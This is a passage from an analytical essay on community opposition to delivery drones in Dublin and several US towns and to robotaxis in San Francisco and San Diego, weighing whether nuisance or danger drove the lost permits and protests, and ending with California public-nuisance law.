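If opposition came from unfamiliarity, it should have faded over time. Eddie Matthews of Blanchardstown took very little notice of the drones at first and started to mind when the flights became "more incessant". One of Manna's customers described the opposite experience, comparing the drones to airplanes that "you get used to". Two accounts aren't enough to settle the question, but Matthews's account fits the nuisance explanation better than the unfamiliarity one.

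Besides noise, residents complained about privacy, and Matthews said that the unpredictable flights made vulnerable people anxious. Fergal McCarthy, who flies drones to inspect roofs and construction sites, complained that small operators could once fly below 30 meters in the area without asking anyone, but had to apply to air traffic control after Manna arrived.

### The dispute over the Trinity College study

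Manna defended itself with a study by John Kennedy of Trinity College Dublin, first issued in November 2024 and revised in May 2025. Kennedy fed data from Manna's test flights into noise-mapping software and checked the results against further flights. DroneXL's *Manna Points to Trinity Study After Coolmine Refusal* gives the main results. A drone cruising at 65 meters produces up to 59 dB at a house directly below it for about ten seconds, against a background of about 52 dB. A drone hovering to make a delivery produces 66 to 68 dB. Kennedy concluded that the noise would stay within the World Health Organization's guidance for aircraft unless a single route carried 300 to 450 flights a day.

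A simple calculation gives roughly the same result as Kennedy's range. The WHO recommends keeping average aircraft noise below 45 dB, on a scale much like DNL but with an added penalty for evening flights. A flight heard at a steady 59 dB for ten seconds has a sound exposure level of 69 dB. Under the DNL formula, ignoring the evening penalty, about 350 such flights a day would reach 45 dB (69 + 25.4 − 49.4). Kennedy's range still has the same weakness as any daily average.

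The inputs are more doubtful. The noise assessment that Manna commissioned for Coolmine found that its drones reached an average maximum of 66 dB in transit and 78 dB while delivering, which are 7 dB and at least 10 dB higher than Kennedy's numbers. If the two sets of figures are comparable, each passing drone carries five times as much sound energy as Kennedy estimated, and the limit drops from about 350 flights a day to about 70. They may not be, because the drones might have flown at different heights and a maximum captures only the loudest moment of a pass. Most homes would probably have stayed under the lower limit because the deliveries went in many directions, but homes right beside a busy hub, which hear the drones leave and come back, might not have.

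Fingal's Air and Noise Unit objected mainly to the method behind the averages. Manna's consultants had used British guidelines from 2014 that assume a new noise resembles the sounds already there, but the unit said that road traffic dominates the area's noise and that drones sound very different. The listening experiments support the council on this point. The unit also noted that the consultants had considered Coolmine alone and left out the combined noise of the two hubs, a serious omission if Coolmine made only a quarter of the flights.

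DroneXL, which is sympathetic to Manna, wrongly blames the planners for judging drones by a method built for road traffic. Manna's consultants chose that method, and the council criticized it. DroneXL correctly points out that the council never found drones inherently too loud for a residential area. The council found that Manna had not supplied enough evidence that it could avoid harmful noise. It then concluded that "in the absence of sufficient evidence" the hub caused "serious noise pollution", a stronger claim than a lack of evidence can justify. The decision depended on who had the burden of proof, and the council unsurprisingly put it on Manna, which was asking to keep a hub it had opened without permission.

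### Six hundred complaints

Manna has said it gets one complaint for every 500 deliveries. At that rate, its 300,000 deliveries by June 2026 would have led to about 600 complaints, including about 180 from the 90,000 deliveries in Dublin 15. Some accounts include Manna's flights in Finland and the United States in the 300,000, so the Irish total could be a bit lower.

Manna's supporters outnumbered these complaints. The company counted more than 1,100 Dublin 15 residents who contacted their representatives in support of drone delivery in November 2025, and more than 6,000 people signed a petition for it. But a planner has to judge how the noise affects the homes it reaches rather than count letters, and support from customers elsewhere doesn't reduce that effect.

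Complaints per delivery is also a misleading measure, because a person who hears 20 drones a day does not complain 20 times a day. Most people complain once or twice and then give up, or never complain at all. Doubling the number of flights could therefore halve the complaint rate while making everyone under the route more annoyed. One family estimated in its submission to the council that a single delivery might fly over 300 properties. If so, Manna got one complaint for every 150,000 times a drone flew over a property, but that low rate would not show that residents accepted the flights.

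### Why Manna stopped flying in Ireland

On June 19, 2026, three days after the Dundrum refusal, Manna announced a "strategic pause" of its Irish deliveries. In the statement, reproduced in sUAS News' *Manna Air Delivery Announces Strategic Pause of Delivery Operations* (2026), the company blamed the lack of a national policy for commercial drones, which left decisions to local planners. It said it would concentrate on countries where regulation was moving faster, such as the United States and Britain, and did not mention noise.

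Manna had plausible business reasons to leave. Earlier that week, The Irish Times' *Drone delivery company Manna racks up losses of €50m* (2026) had drawn attention to its finances, and the American market is far bigger than the Irish one. With investors to satisfy, the company might have left even if its neighbors had welcomed it.

The timing suggests otherwise. On April 1 Manna had announced 400 new jobs, 300 of them in Ireland, after raising $50 million. It would hardly have done so if it had been planning to abandon Irish deliveries for commercial reasons. According to The Irish Times' *Manna announces ‘strategic pause’ that grounds drone deliveries in Ireland*, Cork City Council sent warning letters about Manna's base there in April, and the Coolmine and Dundrum refusals followed within eleven weeks of the jobs announcement. Permission for the Blanchardstown hub, the busiest in Dublin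 15, was due to run out on August 22. To keep the hub, Manna would have had to go back to the council that had already refused the company three times. The day before the pause, The Irish Times' *Manna’s Irish growth plans grounded for now by local opposition* (2026) linked the company's troubles to opposition from its neighbors.

Manna stopped everything at once, which fits the business explanation better. It could have kept flying from Blanchardstown for two more months and applied for an extension, and it could have appealed against the Coolmine refusal, though it never made clear whether it had. The refusals probably made growth in Ireland impossible in the short term, and the losses made it too expensive to wait or appeal. A richer company with the same refusals might have stayed.

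The four refusals count as losses of license even if the pause was purely commercial, so this uncertainty matters less than it seems for the count of places that lost a service. Noise was the stated ground for the Coolmine refusal and was central to the opposition in Dublin as a whole. But these were planning decisions, and the kind of decision encouraged people to talk about noise, as it did in College Station.

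Healy promised that Manna "will be back" once Ireland clarifies its policy and planning rules (Walsh, 2026, *Drone delivery firm Manna to cease deliveries in Ireland*). The Irish government had announced a national drone framework in 2025 but had not put it into effect when Manna paused deliveries. Moving abroad has not solved Manna's problem. By August, The Irish Times' *From Blanchardstown to Oklahoma* (2026) was describing a slow start in the United States, where Tulsa residents were also worried about buzzing drones.

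### Refusals before the first flight

In the autumn of 2026, several American communities acted against delivery drones before anyone there had heard one. The biggest was Portland, Oregon, where Amazon wanted to launch from a warehouse in the north of the city and deliver within 7.5 miles. Kirchmeier (2026) reports in *What's Amazon's next move on drone deliveries?* that the FAA had approved up to 1,000 flights a day from the site. Over a 15-hour day, that would be one departure every 54 seconds.

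Residents' emails led two Portland councilors to propose a pause (Quinn, *City council votes on drone moratorium request*, 2026). On October 14 all eleven councilors present voted to consider a moratorium on building drone facilities. State law requires the city to wait at least 45 days after that vote before adopting one, so the earliest possible date was November 28 (OPB, *Portland considers moratorium on delivery drones*, 2026). Amazon had canceled its first planning meeting with the city the day before the vote.

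The drone moratorium has not yet come to a vote. On the morning of December 2, the council debated a moratorium on the city's own use of AI, but the agenda listed in Windowbox's *Portland City Council AM Session transcript, Dec 02, 2026* (2026) had no item on drones. Kaye, writing on December 7, still expected the drone vote soon.

In October, residents of Westborough, Massachusetts, overwhelmingly approved a bylaw that restricts drone delivery, according to CBS News' *Massachusetts town approves new bylaw to restrict Amazon drone deliveries*. On October 30, Amazon asked the town's planning board for permission to withdraw its application, according to Gehr (2026), *After backlash, Amazon withdraws plans for drone deliveries*. CBS News' *Amazon withdraws controversial drone delivery plan in Central Massachusetts town for now* reports that the company plans to submit a revised version. Kirchmeier's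 article, which appeared the same day, noted that an informal search had found no case of Amazon canceling a drone project because of opposition from local government, but Westborough appears to be one.

North Myrtle Beach, South Carolina, also rejected Amazon's drones, according to a local newspaper story that Kaye cites. *Seminole council rejects Walmart drone delivery proposal* (Putnam, 2026) reports that the city council in Seminole, Florida, voted 4–3 in May against negotiating over a launch site in a Walmart parking lot. In East Cobb, Georgia, more than 1,200 people signed a petition against a site for Wing's drones at Walmart, and the proposal failed. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Neighbors win fight against Walmart drone delivery site in East Cobb* lists their concerns as noise, safety and privacy. Drones were already delivering for Walmart elsewhere around Tampa Bay and Atlanta, but this did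 not reassure these neighborhoods.

People in these places were reacting to what they expected, and in Portland they seem to have expected nuisance more than injury. Residents near the warehouse cited noise, privacy and the environment, and pointed to the experience of neighborhoods in Texas. A conservation group told the council that the noise and shadows of drones can harm birds. But Maxine Dexter, who represents Portland in Congress, listed danger to people on the ground before noise. The Amazon crash in Michigan on November 20 came after Portland's vote and Westborough's bylaw, so it can't have caused either, though earlier crashes might have contributed.

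The protest in Richardson has not grounded any drones there, but it may have helped keep them out of Portland. This complicates the test in which news from other cities should have little effect on annoyance. News did spread, as the unfamiliarity explanation predicts, but much of it was about noise.

Portland's neighbors also had a practical reason to act early. Jessica Marquez of the Kenton Neighborhood Association argued to the council that a moratorium vote cost "practically nothing", while an approval would be hard to undo. Someone who expects only a moderate nuisance could accept that argument, so early opposition is weak evidence of strong fear or annoyance.

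### Christiansburg, Virginia

Wing started delivering in Christiansburg in October 2019, with the first on-demand drone delivery service to homes in the United States. In the fall of 2020, Virginia Tech researchers surveyed the area and published the results as *Perspectives on drone delivery*, which Wing contrasts with older polls. Of 821 respondents, 87% liked the idea of drone delivery, including 53% who liked it "a great deal", and 7% disliked it. In answer to an open question about drawbacks, respondents mentioned noise most often.

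The respondents were not a random sample. The researchers mailed invitations to 13,774 households, at most 6% of which replied, and also ran a Facebook advertisement. About 62% of respondents had a college degree, compared with about 33% of Americans, and many described themselves as open to new technology. The stated margin of error, at most five percentage points, accounts for chance but not for the possibility that drone enthusiasts were more likely to answer.

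But selection alone probably can't explain the result. Supporters outnumbered opponents by about 12 to 1, so if the town was evenly split, supporters must have been about 12 times as likely as opponents to respond. If they were three times as likely, which is already a large bias, about 80% of those with an opinion were in favor.

There are other reasons to distrust the number. Wing paid to distribute the survey, and the Virginia Tech group had worked with the company since 2016, helped it get FAA certification, and joined it in promoting the service to the public. The survey took place during the pandemic, when contact-free delivery was unusually attractive, and 58% of respondents said the pandemic had improved their opinion of drone delivery. The main question asked about the *idea* of drone delivery, so people could answer favorably and still dislike drones flying near their homes.

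The survey's biggest problem is that it drew respondents from anywhere in the surrounding county and did not separate people under the flight paths from everyone else. Only 16% had received a delivery, and 77% had heard of the service through the media. Many respondents may never have seen a drone delivery, and Wing makes the same objection to the older polls.

Outreach is another possible explanation. Wing and Virginia Tech spent several months talking to residents and local organizations before the first flight, instead of opening a hub and applying for permission later. But only 16% of respondents remembered meeting Wing's staff at an outreach event. Manna says it also held public meetings and briefed elected officials, although Michael Dooley of the residents' group Drone Action D15 disputes that it consulted enough when it started. Early outreach may well have helped Wing, but the survey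 can't show how much because there was no comparable town where Wing skipped it.

Low volume is the simplest explanation for the lack of protest. Wing averaged 57 orders a week in 2020, or about 11 on each of its five flying days, though its busiest day had 97. Its base was in an industrial and commercial area, and it delivered to neighborhoods within three miles. The table compares Christiansburg with the places where flight numbers are available. The first three rows show estimates or records of actual traffic, and the last two show how many flights the FAA allowed.

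| Place | Flights a day | Location of the launch site | Signs of opposition | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiansburg | About 11 | Industrial and commercial area | 7% of survey respondents disliked the idea | Service was running when the survey took place |
| Coolmine hub, Dublin | 26 on an average Saturday, 42 at most | Industrial estate in a suburb | Written objections about noise | Council refused permission because of noise |
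| Dublin 15, all hubs | About 105 | Shopping center and industrial estate | About 180 complaints, by Manna's rate | Manna paused, citing the lack of a national policy |
| College Station | 200 allowed, 469 requested | Next to residential neighborhoods | About 150 comments to the FAA | Amazon chose not to renew its lease |
| Portland | 1,000 allowed, none flown | Warehouse near several neighborhoods | Many emails to councilors | Amazon canceled its meeting; moratorium vote pending |

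Christiansburg had by far the fewest flights, which fits the evidence that annoyance rises with the number of flights. But that number doesn't explain the outcomes elsewhere very well. Coolmine lost its permission with 26 flights on a typical Saturday, and Portland turned against Amazon before any flights began.

Timing seems to matter at least as much. Manna needed a council's permission for Coolmine, and Amazon needed planning approval in Portland and Westborough and a new lease in College Station. In each place, the company had to seek approval or decide whether to stay while its neighbors were angry. In Richardson, the drones were already flying when the protests began, and residents have not found a similar opportunity to stop them.

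The Christiansburg survey also measures opinion rather than protest. Seven percent of a town of 22,163 is about 1,550 people, ten times the number of comments Amazon's plan drew in College Station. A drone company could have the support of 87% of a town and still lose its launch site if enough of the other 13% lived next to the site.

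## Robotaxis that block streets and the traffic-cone protests

The usual complaint about robotaxis is that they stop in the road. This mostly delays the drivers, cyclists and bus passengers behind them, but sometimes also a fire crew.

### Why a robotaxi stops

A robotaxi's software estimates what each nearby object is and where it will go next, then plans a path that avoids them all. A fire hose across the road or a police officer waving traffic through can leave the software with no path that it rates as safe enough. The car then tries to reach a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stop that puts people in as little danger as possible. It pulls over if it can, and otherwise stops in the lane with its hazard lights flashing.

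The next step is to ask a person for help. Markey (2026), a letter from US senator Ed Markey to the federal car safety regulator, describes the remote staff who help guide these cars through difficult or uncertain situations. Markey's office found that some of Waymo's remote staff work in the Philippines. If remote help fails, the company sends a crew to move the car by hand.

According to firefighters' reports from June 2023, a Waymo stopped outside a San Francisco fire station and kept Engine 2 from leaving for an emergency call. A "flustered" Waymo employee needed over two minutes to get the car to move. Two days later a driverless car blocked the same engine in the same station, and moving it took more than eight minutes.

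Such stops are common because robotaxis are cautious about crashing. A car should stop when *p* × *C* is greater than *B*, where *p* is the chance that carrying on causes a crash, *C* is the harm from the crash and *B* is the harm from blocking the street. Suppose a crash is 10,000 times as bad as a blockage. The car should then stop whenever *p* is above 1 in 10,000. If it meets 1,000 confusing scenes with a crash risk of 1 in 1,000 each, it stops at all of them and prevents about one crash. With these invented numbers, the stops prevent about ten times as much harm as they cause. But in about 999 of the scenes nothing would have happened, and the people waiting behind see a clear road and a car that won't move.

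Ziwen Wan, a doctoral student who studied open-source driving software, described the same trade-off in KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*. Wan said programmers make the cars very conservative because a safety violation would be serious, so the cars sometimes fail to drive normally when it is safe. Wan did not study the software used by Waymo or by Cruise, the robotaxi company then owned by General Motors.

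The trade gets worse if a company sets *B* too low, and in 2023 companies had a reason to do so. A company whose car crashes faces lawsuits and perhaps the loss of its permit, but when its car blocks a bus, the passengers bear the delay. A human driver in California who fails to yield to a fire engine faces a $490 fine and a point on the license, according to Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues (2023), in *CPUC Status Conference*, a set of slides from San Francisco's fire, police and transportation officials. But police could not cite a driverless car for a moving violation, as the heads of three city agencies complained that May (Tumlin, Chang and Hillis (2023), in *San Francisco Comments on the Draft Resolution Approving Authorization for Waymo*).

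Stopping can also be dangerous. When a Waymo stopped in the lane to load a passenger on Castro Street in April 2023, several drivers crossed the double yellow line to get around it. Other complaints on the city's list involved too little caution, as when cars ran over fire hoses and drove through caution tape.

### San Francisco's records

In April 2022, a Cruise car in San Francisco blocked a fire truck that was answering a call, and in July a group of Cruise cars clustered in the street (IoT World Today, *GM’s Cruise and Waymo both offer fully driverless rides in the city*, 2023). On the night of September 23, five Cruise cars blocked lanes on Mission Street, one of several disruptions to the city's Muni transit system described in *San Francisco Officials Detail Self-Driving Car ‘Mayhem’ in Letter to State* (Ionescu, 2023). The city counted at least 92 incidents between late May and December.

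Nobody designed this record in advance. Emergency managers began to notice 911 calls about driverless cars obstructing traffic in late May 2022, and the city then collected reports from the public, its own employees, the news and social media. Tumlin and colleagues give the monthly figures for early 2023:

| Month | Cruise | Waymo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 19 | 5 | 24 |
| February | 19 | 10 | 29 |
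| March | 59 | 34 | 93 |
| April | 57 | 30 | 87 |

Both companies' incident counts more than tripled between February and March. Two separate software systems are unlikely to have gotten worse in the same month. The cars may have been driving more, since Waymo was expanding its driverless service, and more people may have known where to complain. A windstorm on March 21 probably added some incidents, but it can't explain April's count.

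By August 7, 2023, the total had reached almost 600 reported incidents. City officials thought this was a small fraction of the real number, because most people who get stuck behind a robotaxi never report it. But the officials also had an incentive to find incidents, because they were asking the state to limit the companies. Cruise and Waymo could have settled the question by disclosing how often their cars stopped unexpectedly, but neither did, and the public version of Cruise's answers to federal regulators had the relevant figures blacked out. Without the number of stops per mile, nobody outside the companies could tell whether the cars were getting better or worse.

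Cruise and Waymo caused 12 reported incidents involving Muni between September 2022 and March 2023, including a bus blocked on a narrow street and a car that stopped just in front of a light-rail train (Taylor (2023), in *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*). The transit data is limited, and the true figure could be much higher.

The fire department's record is better, because officers wrote a report on each case. Its chief, Jeanine Nicholson, said in July 2023 that her team had logged 66 incidents since May 2022. A month later the department counted about 50 written reports for 2023 alone, which is roughly consistent with her total. An activist told the newsletter Disconnect that all 66 happened in 2023, but that is inconsistent with the department's count.

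Fifty reports in seven months is few compared with the department's workload. Its busiest engine company, Engine 3, goes to about 9,100 calls a year, or about 5,300 in seven months. Even if every report had come from that one engine, robotaxis would have interfered with less than 1% of its calls. The department responds that a fire can double in size in a minute. Firefighters also can't get a robotaxi to move with eye contact or a gesture, as they can with other cars, because they have to reach a remote adviser first.

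Both companies replied that their cars were far safer than human drivers and had driven millions of driverless miles without killing anyone or causing a life-threatening injury. That may well have been true, but firefighters were complaining about blocked engines, which crash records don't measure. When the city reviewed sample incidents with the companies, both blamed errors by their remote advisers.

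Waymo asked the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services, for permission to charge for rides at all hours, on more than 95% of San Francisco's road miles, with no limit on fleet size. The city wanted the state to limit the hours, area and number of cars, and to lift those limits as the cars improved, rather than ban them. The commission's draft approval acknowledged that unplanned stops block traffic and interfere with transit, but it imposed no conditions and encouraged Waymo to be "thoughtful".

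### The Week of Cone

Safe Street Rebel, an anonymous San Francisco group that campaigns for cycling, walking and transit, found that it could stop a robotaxi by putting a traffic cone on its hood. Members had seen a cone on the hood of a disabled car at Critical Mass, a group bicycle ride. Robotaxis treat cones as a sign of an emergency, so the car stays where it is until someone removes the cone, which a remote adviser cannot do.

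In early July 2023 the group posted a video that explained the trick and announced a "Week of Cone" before the commission's vote on July 13. One post drew about 4.6 million views. On the night of July 8, a reporter from Mission Local (2023) followed four members as they stopped three cars in about 45 minutes. Their rules were to choose empty cars, avoid bus stops and intersections, and leave alone any cone that marked a real hazard. But the windows were dark, and one Waymo turned out to have an angry passenger inside.

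Company crews could arrive within about ten minutes, so each cone blocked part of a street for about that long. On its busiest night that week, the group stopped about ten cars. The city's April record averages about three incidents a day, so the protesters briefly caused more blockages of the kind the city recorded than the robotaxis did. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency agreed with many of the protesters' complaints but refused to endorse anything that disabled more cars. Waymo called the coning vandalism, and Cruise warned that it could cause congestion.

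In the video, the group's main complaint was that the cars "block buses, emergency vehicles, and everyday traffic", and it disputed the companies' promise to reduce collisions. The group also called the cars a surveillance nightmare and objected that the city had never consented to being a testing ground. In the Disconnect interview, the activist gave a different main reason. The group saw robotaxis as a threat to the city's goals on climate, transit use and pedestrian deaths, and believed that "all cars are bad", whoever drives them.

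This makes the campaign weaker evidence for the nuisance explanation than it looks. Robotaxis did block buses, which gave the group an argument that people who like cars could accept. But Safe Street Rebel would have opposed robotaxis even if they had never blocked anyone, because they are cars. Researchers would therefore code the protest as a response to nuisance or as opposition to cars depending on whether they used its video or the interview.

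### What the cones changed

The commission postponed its vote from July 13 to August 10. The group called the delay "a sign that our campaign is working", but the fire department is a more likely reason. On August 7, the commission held a conference on how driverless cars interact with first responders, where Nicholson and colleagues presented the slides on the 600 incidents. Despite the cones and the slides, the commissioners voted 3–1 to let both companies carry paying passengers at all hours.

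The city kept objecting. Chang and Hillis (2023) asked the commission on August 16 to suspend the Cruise approval. The city's transportation agency, SFMTA, joined a request to reconsider Waymo's approval, partly because Waymo was still not required to report street interference.

Later in August, a Cruise car and a fire truck collided, and a passenger went to the hospital. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) quickly made Cruise halve its fleet, which had been 100 cars by day and 300 at night. The city had not won any limit on the number of cars before then, despite hundreds of reports of blocked streets over more than a year. Cruise's service in San Francisco ended after a worse crash that October.

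The protest probably did more for public awareness than for policy. The activist said most people hadn't known the state was about to decide, and the group received interview requests from about 35 news outlets. It is unclear how many residents the protest persuaded. The activist said most San Franciscans disliked the cars but gave no figures, and more than 80,000 people were on Waymo's waiting list.

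One of the firefighters' requests, for a faster way to keep the cars away from emergencies, became law. A 2024 California statute, reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines an "emergency geofencing message" that officials can use to direct a driverless car to leave or avoid an area.

### The 2025 power cut and after

In December 2025, a power cut stalled Waymo cars across San Francisco. Human staff took too long to answer the cars' requests for confirmation, according to an article summarized in the OECD's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Cause Community Disruption and Service Failure in California*. Cars stopped for two minutes or more nearly 1,600 times, according to TechCrunch, as cited by the automated news site Machine Herald (2026). Crews had to retrieve more than 60 cars, so about 96% of the stoppages ended without a crew.

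Unlike human drivers, the cars in a robotaxi fleet all run much the same software, so a citywide event can confuse all of them at once. Suppose 30 cars a minute ask for help, and 20 remote staff can each answer one request a minute. The queue grows by ten cars a minute, so after an hour 600 cars are waiting, and the next car to stop will wait half an hour. A company with only enough remote staff for an ordinary day will have this kind of backlog when the city most needs clear streets.

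WIRED's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse* reports that a 911 operator spent 53 minutes on hold on Waymo's hotline. Mary Ellen Carroll, head of San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, told city leaders that a flood of such calls can delay help for people in life-and-death situations. Waymo said it had since changed some policies and increased its training with first responders.

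In March 2026, a robotaxi in Austin, Texas, briefly blocked an ambulance on its way to a shooting, CBS News reported. Austin had logged 230 issues with self-driving cars, though the Texas Tribune (2026) noted that accidents there were rare. After San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks, dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic in the Presidio, a large park, and some ran out of power and had to be towed. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) mentions no injuries.

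Officials responded within weeks. On July 8 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, wrote to driverless car developers (NHTSA, 2026). Its head, Jonathan Morrison, listed cases of cars blocking ambulances and firefighters, and called the inability to respond properly to emergency scenes a "functional insufficiency" (Claims Journal, *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*, 2026). San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, asked the state for standards that would include proof that the cars can handle large crowds, according to KQED. On July 28 he backed a bill in Congress from Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, that would require a 24-hour hotline and let officials keep the cars out of emergency areas. Lurie had come into office promoting Waymo, but by late July some residents were souring on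 cars they had once embraced (DiFeliciantonio, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*, 2026).

It is hard to say whether the cars had become worse. Firefighters told WIRED that they had, but Lurie spoke of improvement over a couple of years. The fire department had 31 internal documents about interference by July 2026, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026). It logged about 50 reports in seven months of 2023, so the 31 must cover a shorter period or a narrower kind of case. The same article describes a failure caused by caution, in which a Waymo meets a fire engine nose to nose, detects the siren and stops when the crew needs it to back up. Connie Chan, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, was preparing a fee for companies whose cars impede an emergency response, which would raise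 *B*.

San Diego had much less experience with the cars when it acted. In January 2026 the board of its transit system voted nearly unanimously to oppose Waymo expanding without local oversight, in a debate about drivers' livelihoods (KPBS, *MTS board opposes expansion of Waymo in San Diego*, 2026). On September 14 the city council unanimously passed a resolution urging the state to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars operate (Voice of San Diego, *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo*, 2026). The resolution also backs Mullin's bill and protections for workers (KOGO News, *SD Rollout Of Autonomous Cars To Slow Down?*, 2026). *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* (Trevellyan, 2026) connects the vote to news of robotaxis impeding first responders.

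The resolution is not binding, because the state controls the permits. Concern about jobs was also a cause, along with nuisance and danger. The council members who sponsored the resolution appeared beside transportation workers and labor leaders, and the campaign's first vote was about jobs, months before the blocked ambulances made national news. In November local officials renewed the push for local control after California barred Waymo from the state's freeways and after an incident at a San Diego trolley station (Murga (2026), in *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*).

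### How to classify a delayed ambulance

The OECD page on the power cut shows how easily the same obstruction can get different labels. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to sort news articles by whether they describe actual harm (an "incident"), plausible future harm (a "hazard") or neither. Two California newspapers ran a story under the same headline about the power cut and a lawsuit over Waymo's charging lots. The monitor labeled one copy a hazard and the other an incident.

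Counts of crashes and injuries miss the deaths robotaxis cause by delaying emergency crews. Suppose robotaxis delay 80 crews a year by two minutes each, roughly the rate of reports in San Francisco in 2023. Suppose also that one call in 50 is a cardiac arrest, and that each lost minute cuts the patient's chance of survival by ten percentage points. The expected toll is then 80 × 1/50 × 0.2 = 0.32 deaths a year, or about one every three years. The cardiac arrest share and the survival loss are rough guesses.

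Counting every delayed emergency crew as danger has the opposite problem, because it treats a few delayed ambulances as representative of hundreds of blocked buses. The table applies both rules to the main episodes.

| Episode | Political response | Cause if danger means a crash or injury | Cause if delaying a rescue also counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked streets and fire crews, 2022–23 | City asked for limits; state refused | Nuisance | Both |
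| Cruise collision with a fire truck, August 2023 | State halved Cruise's fleet | Danger | Danger |
| Cars at emergency scenes | 2024 state law on geofencing | Nuisance | Danger |
| Power cut, December 2025 | City hearing | Nuisance | Both |
| July 4 traffic jam, 2026 | Mayor asked the state for standards | Nuisance | Mostly nuisance |
| Blocked ambulances and fire engines, 2026 | Federal letter and bill | Nuisance | Danger |
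| San Diego resolution, September 2026 | Request to the state | Nuisance and jobs | Danger and jobs |

Nuisance explains nearly every political response under the narrow rule, but danger at least partly explains most of them under the broad one. A researcher counting the responses could therefore get either result by choosing the definition.

The choice of rule matters much less for losses of permission to operate, because the table doesn't contain any. Obstruction has led to hearings, letters and one modest state law, but Waymo still operates in San Francisco. If the claim about places is that nuisance makes operators lose their permission, the street blockages by robotaxis don't support it under either rule.

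What officials did before the emergency also doesn't show whether nuisance or danger caused San Francisco's opposition. A Cruise car blocked a fire truck in April 2022, a month before the city started its list, so blocked crews and blocked traffic were both part of the dispute from the beginning. The officials' words don't help much, because they may reflect the audience. In College Station, a letter to a noise review was naturally about noise. San Francisco was writing to a commission with a legal duty to protect public safety, so it described a blocked lane as a hazard. The Los Angeles City Council (2026) resolution on driverless cars also lists obstructed traffic and interference with emergency responders together as "public safety concerns".

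The fairest way to handle delayed rescues is to record them separately and run the test twice, counting them once as nuisance and once as danger. Surveys can avoid the problem by asking residents separately how much the stopped cars annoy them and how likely they think it is that one will delay an ambulance.

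## Noise at robotaxi charging lots and the law of public nuisance

Robotaxis can also disturb people when off the road. In late July 2024, Waymo began keeping some of its cars in a rented lot at Second and Harrison Streets in San Francisco, next to several apartment buildings. From July 28 the cars honked at one another, often before dawn. In ABC7 Chicago's *San Francisco residents complain of late-night honking from Waymo driverless cars* (2024), Russell Pofsky, who lived nearby, complained of waking up more times in two weeks than in the previous 20 years.

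The honking came from a safety feature Waymo had recently added, which made its cars honk when another car backed too close to them, in case a human driver wasn't looking. Robotaxis maneuvering around each other as they returned to the lot set off each other's horns, which heise online's *Honking in parking lots at night* describes as chain reactions. Sophia Tung, who lived on the 13th floor above the lot, streamed the lot online with two cameras. According to NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix*, she noticed that the honking got worse when the cars bunched up.

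Waymo updated the software at least twice, but the honking came back. Engadget's *Waymo director says the company's cars won't honk at each other anymore* reports that Vishay Nihalani, the company's director of product and operations, then apologized on Tung's livestream and announced that the cars no longer honked at each other. The Star's *Her livestream of honking robotaxis got Waymo to fix them* (2024) reports that the noise lasted about two and a half weeks. Neighbors had otherwise enjoyed watching the cars, and thousands of people a day were still watching Tung's stream weeks later.

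This is a good test of the nuisance explanation, because the software removed the noise while the same cars kept using the same lot. Opposition seems to have ended when the honking did. But most of the evidence comes from Tung, who had gained an audience from the cars, rather than from neighbors who had only lost sleep.

### Why warning sounds multiply in a lot

Engineers design a car's warning sound to alert one person who might not have noticed the car. On the street, a robotaxi might need to honk at a reversing driver once a day. But if 30 cars return to a lot in an hour and each backs up past four parked robotaxis, the parked cars could honk 120 times in that hour. If the number of cars doubles and the lot stays the same size, the honking would probably more than double, because twice as many cars would arrive and each would probably pass more neighbors.

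Nobody needed those honks. The reversing car had no driver to alert, so Waymo could silence the horns at almost no cost in safety.

Reversing beeps are harder to remove, because staff walk around charging lots and pedestrians use the alleys beside them. In 2025, neighbors of two Waymo lots in Santa Monica, a city next to Los Angeles, complained about beeping. The city replied that federal regulations require electric cars to beep when backing up, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Waymo charging station is driving complaints from neighbors*. The federal standard requires a sound that pedestrians can hear at low speeds, including in reverse, but not necessarily a beep, so a company can choose a gentler sound but not silence. The same rule probably explains some of the humming that residents heard from cars driving slowly through the alley.

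### What counts as a public nuisance

Section 3479 of California's Civil Code defines a nuisance as anything that is injurious to health, offensive to the senses, or an obstruction to the free use of property, if it interferes with "the comfortable enjoyment of life or property". Section 3480 makes a nuisance public when it affects a whole neighborhood or "any considerable number of persons" at the same time, even if some of them suffer more than others. Injury to health is only one of the alternatives, so a city can win by proving offensive noise without proving that anyone is in danger.

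Ordinary irritation is not enough to establish a public nuisance. In *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997), a case about a street gang in San Jose, the California Supreme Court required the interference to be both substantial and unreasonable. It is substantial if it would seriously disturb a normal person living in that place, which rules out complaints that depend on unusual sensitivity. It is unreasonable if the harm outweighs the social usefulness of the defendant's conduct.

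The legal meaning of nuisance is narrower than the everyday one in some ways and broader in others. A robot that blocks a sidewalk for a minute is a nuisance in the everyday sense but probably not in court. Courts can treat toxic fumes, which are a danger, as a public nuisance. A ruling about a "public nuisance" could therefore rest on danger, so anyone counting permissions lost because of nuisance has to read the judge's reasons.

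Official approval does not necessarily protect a business from a nuisance suit. Section 3482 exempts anything a statute expressly authorizes, but courts read that exemption narrowly. In *Greater Westchester Homeowners Association v. City of Los Angeles* (1979), the California Supreme Court let people living near the Los Angeles airport sue over jet noise, even though the law allowed the airport to operate.

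### What a preliminary injunction requires

A nuisance case can take years to reach trial. In the meantime, a judge can issue a *preliminary injunction*, an order that lasts until the case is decided. The judge considers how likely the plaintiff is to win and which side would suffer more while waiting.

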